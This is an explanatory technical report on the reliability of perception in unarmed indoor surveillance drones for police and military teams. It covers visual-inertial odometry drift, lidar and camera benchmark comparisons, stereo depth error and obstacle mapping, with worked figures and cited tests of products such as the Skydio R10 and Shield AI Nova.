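# Reliability and assurance of machine-learning perception in unarmed indoor surveillance drones

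## What an indoor surveillance drone does and what it must perceive

An indoor surveillance drone is a small unarmed aircraft, usually with four rotors (a quadcopter), that soldiers, police officers or rescuers fly into a building to look for people and hazards before anyone walks in. Its camera sends live video by radio to the team outside. Flying indoors is harder than flying outdoors because walls block satellite positioning, rooms may be dark, and the nearest obstacle is often less than a metre away. The drone therefore depends on perception, the software that uses sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and detect nearby obstacles and people. Engineers write some of this software by hand and use machine learning to train the rest on examples. Both kinds make mistakes, and a team may enter an occupied room believing it is empty because of one.

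### Three drones built for the job

Shield AI, a defence company in San Diego, started out with a quadcopter called the Nova. The Associated Press (2017) reported on an early demonstration for US Special Operations Command officials in a mock house in Tampa. The Nova flew itself through the rooms in a few minutes, while a human team can take half an hour to clear a house. By the agency's account, it avoided objects, worked in the dark, mapped the interior, and detected both human forms and the dead spaces where people can hide. The agency did not report how many people were in the house or how many the drone found. One successful run in front of buyers shows that the task is possible, but not how often the drone would succeed.

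The Defense Innovation Unit's *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, describes a more modest quadcopter. It flies to unexplored spaces near the entrance, avoids static obstacles, goes through doors it had earlier identified as closed, and sends back a map and video with a delay under 300 milliseconds. The entry does not mention detecting people.

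Israeli forces flew the Nova in October 2023 to explore tunnels below Gaza. *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Shield AI has since discontinued the Nova because, according to co-founder Ryan Tseng, the Defense Department spends relatively little on quadcopters. The product menu on Shield AI's website in 2026 does not include the Nova.

The R10 is a current model from the Californian manufacturer Skydio, which issued the drone's first release notes on 6 May 2026 (Skydio, 2026). On 9 November, Roebuck (2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal that makes Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. A competitor, BRINC of Seattle, sells the LEMUR 2. Most public information about these drones comes from their manufacturers, and the performance they describe is a claim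 until someone independent measures it.

### From the doorway to the last room

Suppose a police team at the door of a dark house wants to use a drone to find out who is inside. A separate tactical lead may tell the pilot where to enter, which rooms matter most and in what order to search. In the R10's operator manual, Skydio (2026) tells teams to decide before launch whether the drone will retrace its route or hover if the radio link drops, and whether anyone will go in to fetch it if it gets stuck.

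The drone may still have a satellite fix outside the building, but indoors it estimates its own motion by visual-inertial odometry (VIO), which combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation. VIO adds each small movement to the last, so its errors also accumulate, which is called drift. A pilot who steers by video still needs the estimate. Without it, the drone cannot hover in place or retrace its route, and the pilot cannot use the map to tell which room a picture shows.

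The door frame is the first thing the drone could hit. The R10 is 26 centimetres wide and in its default indoor mode keeps 20 centimetres away from obstacles, so it needs an opening of about 66 centimetres. The outdoor mode keeps 71 centimetres away and would need 1.68 metres, wider than most front doors. The software can briefly shrink its margins to get through a gap, and a "confined" mode reduces them to 5 centimetres. At that distance, avoiding the frame depends on the depth estimate, the computed distance from the drone to each visible surface, because an error of a few centimetres can put a propeller guard against the frame.

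The R10's navigation cameras cover only the forward 180 degrees, so in a corridor they do not cover what the drone has just flown past. Outside the cameras' view, the software relies on a coarse map of recent surroundings, about 12 by 12 by 6 metres, in which obstacle data decays after roughly 30 seconds. If the cameras have not viewed a space in that time, the software no longer treats it as safe and restricts movement into it. If the drone hovers facing a wardrobe for a minute, the pilot may therefore be unable to simply back it away.

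When the drone reaches the first bedroom, it begins its main task, looking for people. From the doorway, its camera shows the bed and the window but not the floor on the far side of the bed, the space behind the open door or the inside of the wardrobe. Coverage is the share of the places where a person could be that the sensors have viewed well enough for detection, and a person or a program has to keep track of it. Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs* recounts a search in Denver in which most of a house appeared clear until the pilot used the drone's downdraft to move a curtain and revealed a man. The camera had worked as designed, but the curtain had left a gap in coverage.

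The drone must repeat this work in every room before its battery runs out. The R10 flies for 20 minutes, so in a ten-room house it has less than two minutes per room once the pilot reserves enough charge for the return. Some rooms go unseen because their doors stay shut. After the last room, the team needs one of three results for each room: fully searched with nobody found, somebody found and where, or not fully searched. Each result depends on three estimates: the position must be right so that the finding is assigned to the right room, the coverage must be complete, and the detection must be correct. The R10 can then retrace its route, or land and keep its camera running for up to three hours.

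In *From overwatch to entry*, an article that Skydio sponsored and supplied, Charlton imagines an indoor police mission. A shop's burglar alarm goes off, officers launch an R10 drone through the broken glass door, the remote pilot notices movement at the back, and police arrest a man as he leaves by the rear exit. According to the article, no one had to clear the building. But the arrest does not show that the man was alone, and the article does not establish whether the remaining rooms were empty.

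### What the sensors measure

No single sensor supplies all of these estimates. The table gives the main types, with the conditions that most often defeat them indoors.

| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Visible light arriving from each direction | Darkness, glare, smoke |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off | Glass, bedding and furniture in front of a body; warm objects that resemble one |
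| Stereo cameras | The shift of a point between two images taken side by side, from which software computes distance | Blank walls, repeating patterns |
| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rate of rotation | Small errors that add up within seconds |
| Lidar | Distance, from the return time of a laser pulse | Glass, mirrors, dense smoke |
| Time-of-flight camera | Distance for a whole image at once, from the return of its own infrared light | Short range, sunlight, dark surfaces |
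| Ultrasound | Distance to a nearby surface, from an echo | Soft furnishings, rotor noise, a wide and blurry beam |
| Radar | Distance and speed towards or away from the sensor, from reflected radio waves | Coarse detail, stray reflections off metal |

Lidar, ultrasound and many time-of-flight cameras calculate distance by multiplying the signal's speed by its round-trip travel time and dividing by two. For a wall three metres away, light returns after 20 nanoseconds and sound after about 17 milliseconds. Ultrasound gives slow, coarse measurements, but it reflects off a window pane that a laser passes through.

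Manufacturers combine these sensors differently. Skydio's specifications for the R10 list stereo navigation cameras that need visible light and have a sensing range of 20 metres, plus a separate colour camera for the pilot. They list no thermal camera, lidar, ultrasound or radar. In the dark, the drone switches on its own lamps. Skydio's release notes call this illumination omnidirectional, but the specifications describe forward-facing lights. BRINC claims on its *LEMUR 2* product page that the drone's lidar collects over 570,000 points a second and works without light, and that its thermal camera can see through smoke. The thermal image has 160 by 120 pixels, a tiny fraction of the 4K colour camera's resolution, so a distant or half-hidden person may appear only as a smudge.

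The first Nova had a single camera and a lidar that scanned one flat slice of the room. Its successor, the Nova 2, carried 15 cameras and lit dark rooms with infrared light, which people cannot see, according to Shield AI's undated *Autonomy for the World*.

### Learned parts and programmed parts

A programmed part follows rules that an engineer wrote, often from geometry or physics. A learned part, typically a neural network, uses numerical parameters that a training procedure fitted to thousands or millions of examples. The clearest case of a learned part is the detector, which marks objects of given kinds, such as people, in an image. Nobody can write a rule for what a person under a blanket looks like, so developers collect pictures to train the detector.

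Shield AI lists the Nova 2's software without saying which parts are learned and which are conventionally programmed, but common practice allows a reasonable guess. The detection of people and "portals" is almost certainly learned. The step that uses the colour image to fill in distances the depth cameras failed to measure is probably learned too. The three-dimensional map, which has a resolution of 5 centimetres, and the flight controller, which keeps the drone steady even with a chipped propeller, are more likely conventional engineering. Position estimation is harder to classify, because most systems track visual features with programmed geometry but some newer ones use machine learning for part of the task.

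When a programmed part fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to an assumption, such as that a wall has enough texture to track, and predict where the part will fail again. A learned part has no such written assumption. Its developers can describe the training data and should expect trouble with out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the training data, but they have to test the part to find out exactly where the trouble starts.

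Parts of the drone that don't use machine learning also create risk. Shield AI's engineers found that the Nova 2's critical processes froze for one second in every 80 to 100 because a storage disk was clearing its cache. A drone moving at two metres a second travels two metres blind during each freeze. The engineers also measured heading errors of more than 20 degrees caused by onboard electric currents, which they then corrected for.

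### Manual, assisted and autonomous flight

In manual flight, the pilot controls the drone's motion directly and is responsible for every collision. In assisted flight, the pilot chooses where to go while software holds position and steers around obstacles or slows down near them. In autonomous flight, the software also chooses the route. The Nova explored autonomously. Its successor ranked possible viewpoints by how much new information each should yield, then flew to the best one.

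One aircraft can pass through all of these modes in a single mission. A pilot ordinarily flies the R10 with assistance, but the drone returns along its outbound path autonomously. If it loses both VIO and satellite positioning, it falls back on what Skydio calls Attitude Mode, in which it drifts, does not avoid obstacles and needs constant manual correction. Skydio describes the R10 as an autonomous system, yet the manual requires an actively engaged operator throughout. BRINC deliberately provides less assistance. According to BRINC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the LEMUR 2 keeps a 3D model of its surroundings for obstacle awareness, but the company intends the drone to push against objects when necessary, so the software cannot treat every contact as a failure.

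If a closet is forgotten during a search, that is the pilot's mistake when the drone is assisted, but a software fault when it is autonomous, and software tests have to be able to catch it. Commercial pressure favours fewer people per drone. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) reports an argument by Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, that greater reliability and autonomous flight could let police expand their drone-as-first-responder programmes without an operator for every aircraft. Those programmes mostly send drones to outdoor emergencies. Indoors, the same change would remove the pilot who would think to move a curtain during a search.

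### How an unarmed drone causes harm

The drone can strike an occupant. The R10 weighs 785 grams and reaches 5 metres a second in indoor mode, which gives it about 10 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-kilogram weight gains in falling one metre. Propeller guards help, but Skydio states that obstacle avoidance applies only to stationary objects and tells pilots to keep away from moving ones. That restriction is awkward for a drone whose task is to find people. Avoidance also switches off as soon as a landing begins. Skydio also warns that staring into the R10's lamps at any distance can cause serious eye injuries, but a person in a dark bedroom will not have seen this warning.

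A team can lose a drone inside a building. Skydio's *Meet the Family of Flying Robots* presents the R10 as light and "attritable", meaning that an owner can afford to lose it. The price of the aircraft matters less than the effect on the team, which loses its view of the building in the middle of a search. Someone may also feel pressure to go in after the drone, which is why Skydio advises teams to consider abandoning a trapped one.

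The most serious error is to report an occupied room as empty. Officers then walk in unprepared to meet anyone, or rescuers leave a casualty behind. Engineers use the term "miss" for a person who is present but not reported.

The opposite error is a false alarm, a report of a person or weapon that is not there. It can lead a team to use force against someone holding a phone, or delay a rescue while the team surrounds an empty room. Even a correct sighting may be incomplete. Police1 reports that when deputies in Sacramento County sent a drone into a garage after a man they had earlier seen with a firearm, the video showed a knife in one hand but did not show the other hand. Something warm and moving in a house may also be an animal. *Home-intruding bobcat no match for police drone* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes officers in Kirkland, Washington, who answered a call about loud banging in a home,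 expecting a burglar, and found a bobcat. They backed out and used a drone to watch it from a safe distance. People identified the bobcat, but a detector trained on few examples of wild cats might have failed to do so.

### Reliability, assurance and operating conditions

Reliability is the probability that the drone does a required job without failure, for a stated period or task, under stated conditions. Using this definition requires specifying what counts as a failure, which differs for each of the four harms. For example, a drone that has never hit anyone may still regularly fail to detect people. Measured reliability also depends on whether failures are counted per room or per house. If the statement about each room is right 98 times in 100, and errors in different rooms are independent, then all ten statements about a ten-room house are right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.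 Nearly one mission in five would then include at least one wrong statement. Real errors cluster because the rooms of one house share the same light and furniture, so the true figure could differ a good deal, but a per-room rate always overstates reliability for users who act on the whole house.

Assurance is justified confidence that the reliability is good enough for a stated use, based on evidence that other people can inspect. An assurance case is the structured argument that presents that evidence. A drone can be reliable without assurance if nobody has gathered the evidence. Assurance of one property is also not assurance of another. For example, Skydio (2026) announced on 23 July 2026 that the R10 had joined the US government's Blue UAS Cleared List, which confirms that a drone meets federal requirements on cybersecurity and supply chain. A police department may reasonably want that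 confirmation, but it is not evidence of how often the drone misses a person.

Operating conditions, which engineers also call the operational design domain, are the stated range of buildings, light, air, speed and occupants for which someone claims a given performance. Skydio's list of the R10's limitations partly covers these conditions. It gives numerical limits for wind (up to 10 metres a second) and temperature (from −20 to 50 °C). It also warns that dust, smoke, glass, mirrors, plain walls, very thin objects and flickering lamps may interfere with perception, but mostly without giving limits, so the buyer has to find out how much smoke is too much or how plain a wall can be. The manual does give a threshold for reflective surfaces, those more than 25 centimetres wide, and nearly every bathroom has a mirror larger than that.

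Skydio's website lists a top speed of 8 metres a second with obstacle avoidance on, and 4 in the dark, but the July manual allows 12 in outdoor mode and has no separate limit for darkness. The two documents may describe different software versions. If so, a test result for one version would need to be rechecked before anyone applied it to the other.

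## Estimating position without satellite navigation

With visual-inertial odometry, an error made at the front door is still in the position estimate when the drone reaches the back bedroom. A satellite receiver outdoors does not carry old errors forward in this way, because it takes a new position measurement every second or so.

### How visual-inertial odometry works

The software repeats a cycle many times a second. It first searches a camera image for features, which are small patches it can find again in the next image. The corner of a picture frame is a good feature because the patch looks different if it shifts in any direction. A point on a skirting board is a poor one because the patch looks the same when it slides along the board, and a point in the middle of a white wall is useless.

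The software then matches the features between the two images. Some systems search for each patch near its previous position. Others compute a descriptor, a short string of numbers that summarises the patch, and pair up the most similar descriptors. Some pairs will be wrong. If nothing in the room has moved, a single camera motion should fit all the correct pairs, so the software looks for the motion that fits the most pairs and discards the rest.

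Between one camera image and the next, the inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, often about ten times. The software adds up the rotation rates to get the drone's orientation, removes gravity from the accelerations, and adds those up twice, once for velocity and again for distance. This predicts the drone's position when the next image arrives. Without correction, the prediction becomes inaccurate within seconds, because a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position is off by 2.5 centimetres after one second and by 2.5 metres after ten.

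The software uses the next image to correct the prediction. For each feature whose location it has already estimated, it calculates where the feature should appear in the image and compares that with where it does appear. Suppose a door handle is four metres away and the camera's focal length is 400 pixels. If the drone's predicted position is two centimetres too far to one side, the handle appears two pixels from its expected place. The software adjusts its estimates of the drone's position, orientation and velocity, and of the inertial unit's errors, until the mismatches across all the features are as small as possible.

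A filter makes this adjustment once per image. An optimiser keeps a window of recent images and solves for all of them again with each new image, which takes more computing but lets it correct earlier mistakes. The same calculation can include data from other sensors. *Ultra-Fusion* (2026), a system for up to five kinds of sensor, minimises a single sum of squared errors, with terms for the inertial prediction, the image features, and the distance between each laser point and the surface it should lie on.

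The same process also produces a map. A single camera measures a feature's direction but not its distance, so the software triangulates the feature's location from images taken at two positions. Stereo cameras like the R10's allow this without the drone moving, because the distance between the lenses is known. Once located, each feature serves as a landmark for later position estimates. Storing these landmarks and reusing them when the drone returns is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The landmarks are scattered points, not the floor plan on the pilot's screen, but any error in them carries over to the floor plan.

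### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning can replace one step of this cycle or nearly all of it. The smallest change is to let a neural network choose and describe the features. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) compared one such network, SuperPoint, with a hand-designed method called ORB on driving video with artificial rain. In the heaviest rain, ORB could no longer match any features. SuperPoint still followed each feature for 5.2 images on average, down from 7.9 in clear weather. Conventional geometry still turns the matches into a motion estimate, so an engineer can check whether the matches make sense.

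DROID-SLAM, an older and widely used system, uses a neural network for most of the matching and motion estimation. *CAVERS* (Franchini, Rodríguez-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on recordings from a Spanish cave without retraining it for caves. With a colour-and-depth camera, its position errors of 0.5 to 1.4 metres were similar to those of other camera systems, but its orientation errors of 17 to 44 degrees were the worst of any system in each of the three recordings. With a single camera, it failed every time. MASt3R-SLAM relies even more on its network, which takes two images and returns a position in space for every pixel.

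### Drift, and how a known place removes it

The accelerometer senses the direction of gravity, so the software can correct the error that accumulates in its estimate of the drone's tilt throughout the flight. Nothing similar corrects heading, the direction the drone points on a floor plan. *Tightly-Coupled Radar-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Nissov, Singh and Alexis, 2026) calls long-term heading drift inevitable for this reason. A compass is little help because steel in the building and electric currents in the aircraft disturb it, as Shield AI's engineers found on the Nova 2.

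Small heading errors matter over the length of a building. If a drone enters a 40-metre corridor with its heading estimate 1 degree off, its estimated position at the far end is 40 × tan 1°, or 0.7 metres, to one side of its true position. If the heading is 3 degrees off, the sideways error is 2.1 metres. If the corridor ends at two rooms that share a partition wall, and the drone finds someone a metre from that wall, a 2.1-metre error can put the person in the wrong room on the map. These figures assume that the whole heading error is present from the start. If it grows steadily from zero to 3 degrees along the corridor, the sideways error is about half as large. Errors in the distance travelled cause similar confusion between doors along the corridor, since a 5 per cent error over 40 metres is 2 metres.

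The drone can remove this drift by recognising a place it has already visited, a technique called loop closure. The software stores selected images, called keyframes, with the position it estimated for each. It compares new images with the stored ones, and when two look alike it checks whether their features also line up geometrically. If they do, it can calculate how far the current estimate has drifted. A drone that returns to the front door with its estimate 0.7 metres off can correct its position and spread the correction back along the route, which also moves the far rooms on the map. A marker for a person moves with its room only if the software has tied the marker to the surrounding map rather than to fixed coordinates.

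The correction can come too late. On the way into a building, the drone has not seen any of the places before, and the team may act on the room it reports before it has closed a loop. When the drone flies back down a corridor, it also sees the corridor from the opposite direction, so the new images may not match the earlier ones.

### A return flight with and without GPS

*UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) gives a rare public measurement of drift on a commercial police and military drone, the Skydio X2D. In a University of Massachusetts Lowell test in May 2023, the drone flew 1,200 metres out over a hilly drop zone at Fort Devens and then returned automatically. It landed 2 metres from its starting point when using GPS and 41 metres away when using visual-inertial odometry (VIO). Both returns took three minutes. No other drone in the test could return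 by vision.

The miss is 3.4 per cent of the distance home. A heading error of 2 degrees on the return leg would be enough to produce it, but the handbook, published in January 2025, does not give the cause and reports only one result for each method. Careful research systems using VIO have been much more accurate over a similar distance than the X2D was that day. When Nissov and colleagues flew their own drone about 1,260 metres over an open field, camera-based VIO ended roughly 3 metres off in one flight and less than a metre off in another.

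The X2D's result also does not transfer directly to a house. The test was outdoors, and the X2D is an older model than the R10. Indoors, the route is far shorter and the features are closer, which makes their distance easier to measure, but the light is worse and blank walls fill more of the view. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes the same university's earlier indoor programme, which included 20 test methods, none of them a return-to-home test.

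### Why the estimate goes wrong indoors

Blank walls provide few features for the first step. In a freshly painted stairwell, the handrail may be almost the only source of features, and the software can't determine some movements from features that all lie along one line. It may also match the wrong patches. *ROFT-VINS* (2026) reports that VINS-Fusion, a well-known system, produced noisy paths in dark and textureless places, and attributes them to incorrect feature tracking. *TCB-VIO* (2025) found that in a scene with few features, faster motion caused ORB-SLAM3, another standard system, to lose tracking and not recover.

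Many places in a hotel or office block look the same. For example, when the drone passes a fire door and a row of identical rooms on the second floor, the software can match them with the row it stored on the first. A false match does more damage than ordinary drift because it can shift the position estimate by many metres at once and merge two corridors on the map. The geometric check offers limited protection, since identical corridors have identical geometry.

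In darkness, camera noise hides visual features. The drone's lamps make some of them visible again, but the lamps move with the drone, so a patch of wall changes brightness as the beam passes over it and shadows move across the floor. In one of the cave recordings by Franchini and colleagues, the headlight shifted slightly and the lighting changed abruptly for about a second. ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking and never recovered when it used only the colour-and-depth camera, while adding inertial data let it keep tracking but with severe drift.

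A learned system can also fail in the dark without any sign that it has. In *Confidently Lost*, Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026) ran MASt3R-SLAM on six dark recordings with known camera positions. The software accepts a match when the network's geometry for one image agrees with its geometry for the other to within 10 centimetres. In the dark, the network produced nearly the same geometry for both images whatever the camera was pointing at. The agreement score was 0.936 for two images of pure noise and 0.935 for two real dark images.

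Because of this high score, the system added few keyframes to its map but accepted many place matches. It adds a keyframe only when agreement drops, so in a recording of 1,605 images it kept seven and reported no error. It also treats high agreement as proof that the camera has returned to a known place, so in another recording it accepted 497 of 543 proposed place matches. When Rajule and colleagues compared the accepted feature matches with the true camera positions, 97 to 100 per cent were wrong in the dark, against at most 1.5 per cent in bright light. Network weights adapted to low light gave usable runs on five recordings instead of one, where "usable" meant only that the system kept enough keyframes and that its path could be aligned with the true one. Position errors in those five runs were still between 0.9 and 1.6 metres, and one of the runs was in a room of about three by four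 metres. MASt3R-SLAM does not use an inertial unit, whose measurements might have helped to expose some of the false matches.

Poor light also leads to motion blur, because the camera needs a longer exposure. If a drone turns at 90 degrees a second, the view rotates by 1.8 degrees during a 20-millisecond exposure. For a camera that spreads 90 degrees over 640 pixels, that smears every corner across about 13 pixels, and the software can no longer locate it precisely. Vibration has a similar effect. ORB-SLAM3 without inertial data never finished initializing in the cave on a wheeled robot that shook and turned fast.

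A drone's propellers blow dust up from the floor, and its lamps turn particles near the lens into bright specks. These specks move with the air instead of with the room, so they create false visual features, while the haze behind them obscures the real ones. Franchini and colleagues still list airborne dust as a condition to record, and the nearest measurements come from fog. In simulated night fog on driving video, *SLAM Adversarial Lab* found that ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 0.3 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 to 21 metres. Those distances have little relevance to a bedroom, but the abrupt change suggests that a drone may fly well in light dust and lose its position when the dust gets slightly thicker.

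Software that estimates a drone's position from camera images assumes that its surroundings are still, but people move. If someone walks close to the camera, the largest group of features that move together may be on that person's clothes, and the software then attributes the movement to the drone. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments Under Sensor Degradation*, simulated this by masking the centre of images that four-legged robots had recorded in an underground cavern. A mask covering 3 per cent of the image represented a distant person, and one covering 30 per cent represented someone nearby. At 30 per cent, the error of OpenVINS, which uses a filter, reached 5.5 metres. AirSLAM, which uses learned features, remained stable at that size but was off by 2.8 metres under the largest and fastest-changing masks. The error of ORB-SLAM3,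 which uses optimisation, stayed within 0.15 metres even at 90 per cent. That result is probably optimistic for a real room, because a central mask always leaves the edges of the image clear.

A hard impact can corrupt the estimate in two ways. It may exceed the accelerometer's range, so that the accelerometer reads too low and the velocity estimate is wrong from then on. It may also bend the mount between the camera and the inertial unit, so that the software combines their measurements using the wrong angle. Zhu and colleagues simulated a bent mount with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shifts of up to 5 centimetres. AirSLAM and SchurVINS were the most sensitive to the rotations. OpenVINS was less sensitive to them, but its estimate diverged abruptly once the accelerometer's constant error exceeded about 2.5 times its normal value. These tests changed one number at a time in recorded data,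 whereas a collision with a door frame may change several together. This matters particularly for drones like the LEMUR 2, which BRINC expects to push against objects.

### Cameras and lidar compared

In benchmarks, a system may fail by finishing the route with a measurable error or by losing tracking and reporting no usable position. Tracking loss at least triggers a fallback such as hovering or landing. Average error calculated only over the systems that finished does not account for tracking loss.

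Lidar estimates motion by sliding and turning each new scan until it fits the previous ones. It works in the dark and without visible texture, but it needs surfaces that face in different directions. In a long, plain corridor, the walls fix the drone's sideways position and heading, but the scan fits equally well anywhere along the corridor's length. *Ultra-Fusion* detects this by calculating how strongly the surfaces in a scan constrain each direction of movement, and reduces or removes the lidar's influence when the weakest constraint is close to zero.

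*Towards Robust Sensor-Fusion Ground SLAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, of 40 positioning methods run on recordings from a wheeled robot. The table covers four indoor recordings and lists tracking failures separately from the median error of the methods that finished, which is calculated from the individual results. For the corridor recording, the error is the gap at the end of a loop.

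| Recording | Camera systems that failed | Median error of the others | Lidar systems that failed | Median error of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person moving in front of the robot, 72 m | 1 of 10 | 0.43 m | 0 of 20 | 0.15 m |
| Room lights going on and off, 74 m | 2 of 10 | 1.6 m | 1 of 20 | 0.15 m |
| Camera blocked, 65 m | 9 of 10 | 1.2 m | 0 of 20 | 0.18 m |
| Long corridor, 332 m | 2 of 10 | 7.9 m | 8 of 20 | 12 m |

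Lidar is clearly better in the first three recordings but loses its advantage in the corridor. The only camera system that did not fail when the camera was blocked also counted wheel turns, which a drone cannot do. ORB-SLAM3 failed on all ten recordings that Zhang and colleagues reported, although its predecessor finished half of them and ORB-SLAM3 was the most robust system against masks in the cavern. Some of its failures may therefore reflect how the testers configured it, so the failure counts need some caution. A manufacturer also cannot assume that a system that did well in one benchmark will do well in its drone.

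The cave recordings support the same conclusion as the first three rows. In two traverses of a room about 30 metres long, with a motion-capture system as the reference, all four lidar systems finished with errors of 0.09 to 0.24 metres. Of five camera systems, one lost tracking in both traverses, and the other four had errors of 0.25 to 5.5 metres. Lidar did less well on orientation, with errors of 2 to 6.5 degrees. These errors include tilt as well as heading, but a heading error of a few degrees would be enough to confuse two rooms at the end of a corridor. Franchini and colleagues carried the sensors by hand or on wheels, so the results don't reflect the vibration and sudden turns of a real flight.

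Cameras and lidar tend to fail in different places, so a drone that can carry both has an alternative when one degrades. Zhang and colleagues built a system that relies on lidar until a scan has too few features or fits badly, then switches to the camera, inertial unit and wheels. At the end of the long corridor, its position estimate was off by 1 metre. When artificial noise was added to two corridor recordings, the lidar part alone was off by 6.1 and 26.7 metres, while the switching system was off by 1.7 metres in each. The developers ran these tests themselves, on their own recordings. Carrying both sensors does not guarantee reliable tracking, as two of the eight camera-and-lidar systems in the comparison lost tracking in the corridor.

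Smoke can make both sensors fail at once. Nissov and colleagues flew a drone indoors in darkness and in dense fog to test whether radar could compensate. In a dark building with lamps on, camera-based VIO had an error of 0.55 metres over 210 metres. Without lamps it failed completely, while radar with an inertial unit had an error of 0.42 metres over 202 metres. In two 65-metre flights through fog, the camera system failed both times, while the radar estimate ended within about 20 centimetres of the starting point. Adding the camera to the radar made the result slightly worse in fog, because the few visible features were short-lived and noisy. Fog also degrades lidar, so the team could not use it to check the rest of the route and measured the error only at the end point.

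## Detecting obstacles, including glass, wires and moving people

A drone with a perfect position estimate can still fly into a glass door. For the drone to avoid the door, its software has to estimate the distance to the glass and mark that space as occupied in a map, both early enough for the drone to stop.

### Stereo cameras

The shift of a point between the two images of a stereo pair is called the disparity, and it shrinks as the point gets further away. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the baseline (the distance between the lenses) in metres and *d* the disparity in pixels, the depth *Z* in metres is

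*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*

With a focal length of 400 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, *f* × *B* is 20. A door handle then shifts by 20 pixels at one metre and by 5 pixels at four metres.

If the software misjudges the shift by a small amount δ*d*, the depth is wrong by about *Z*² × δ*d* / (*f* × *B*), so the error grows with the square of the distance. A half-pixel mistake makes the depth wrong by 2.5 centimetres at one metre, 40 centimetres at four metres and 1.6 metres at eight. A wider baseline would reduce the error, but a drone that has to fit through doorways can't be very wide. If the software only searches for shifts of up to 100 pixels, this pair of cameras also cannot measure anything nearer than 20 centimetres, and the drone has to rely on what it mapped on the way in.

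The formula also holds only if the software has paired the right patches, which is difficult on a blank wall. Many depth cameras therefore project a pattern of infrared dots to give the wall texture. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026) describes flights down a 28-metre corridor, past five or six upright panels, with the projector switched off. On average, 25 to 30 per cent of the depth pixels were degraded. The drone could still navigate because its software combined the depth image with a greyscale image, in which the panels remained visible.

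### Depth from one camera

A neural network trained on images with known depths can estimate depth from a single image, using cues such as perspective, overlap and the usual size of familiar things. A single image does not contain absolute scale, because a close-up of a doll's house can look the same as a photograph of a real house. Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026) warn in *AsterNav* that large models often get their scale from objects of known size, and so do badly in disaster scenes that lack them.

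The missing scale can come from another sensor. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the shape of the room from Depth Anything 3, a large general-purpose depth model, and the scale from a depth camera. Its fitting procedure discards readings that are inconsistent with the rest, so false readings from a window do not distort the scale. *Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation* (2025) takes the scale from VIO instead. In both of its real-world trials, a drone reached a target seven metres away behind concrete pillars in a dusty, catacomb-like space. However, this method's depths depend on the motion estimate, so if VIO overestimates movement by 10 per cent, every depth is 10 per cent too large and the drone brakes late.

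Networks can also fill the gaps in a measured depth image. *Time-Optimized Safe Navigation in Unstructured Environments through Learning Based Depth Completion* (2025) reports that a quadcopter with such a network cleared three indoor courses. It also reports that an object close to the camera could badly distort the rest of the depth image. This limitation matters indoors, where something is nearly always close to the camera.

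### Active ranging

A stereo camera's depth error grows with the square of distance. Lidar and ultrasound sensors avoid this by timing the return of their own signal, but that signal weakens with distance until noise hides it. For the ultrasound sensor in Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues' *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (2026), moving an obstacle from half a metre to two metres away cuts the echo by 17 decibels, to about a fiftieth of its power. The propellers also produce ultrasonic noise. At hovering thrust, this noise was stronger than the echo from a 6-centimetre plastic pole one metre away.

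### From distances to a map

The planner, the software that chooses the drone's path, needs a map of where the drone can fit. A common method divides the building into small cubes, such as the 5-centimetre ones in the Nova 2's map. Every cube starts as unknown. For each depth measurement, the software draws a line from the sensor to the measured point and counts this as evidence that the cubes along the line are free and the cube at the end is occupied. Cubes behind that point stay unknown.

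Single measurements are often wrong, so the software stores the probability that each cube is occupied. Suppose a measurement that ends in a cube multiplies the odds that it is occupied by 7/3, and a measurement that passes through it multiplies them by 2/3. If a cube starts at even odds, one hit raises the probability to 70 per cent. This works well for walls but can erase a wire. If the sensor hits the wire in one image out of four and measures the wall behind it in the other three, the odds fall by about 31 per cent every four images. After 12 images, the probability is 25 per cent and the software marks the cube as free, even though the sensor detected the wire three times.

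The planner then expands every occupied cube by the drone's radius and a safety margin and looks for a path through the remaining space. Developers must also decide how the planner handles unknown cubes. Treating them as blocked can keep the drone out of a room it has not viewed, but treating them as passable can send it into a gap that exists only in the map. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a glass door in a corridor where the depth camera left a hole in the map. A standard planner drew a path straight through the glass, though they did not fly it. Treating unknown cubes as blocked would not always have prevented the error, because a sensor that measures the wall behind a pane marks the pane itself as free.

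### How early the drone must detect an obstacle

Between the moment an obstacle becomes visible and the moment the drone starts to slow down, the camera has to take an image, the software has to process it, and the motors have to respond. If this latency is *t*, the speed is *v* and the drone brakes at a constant *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 2 metres per second, with a latency of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 0.4 metres before it starts to slow and another 0.5 metres while braking, so its centre moves 0.9 metres in all. A drone as wide as the R10 has a radius of 13 centimetres, so its centre must be at least 1.03 metres from the obstacle when the camera first detects it.

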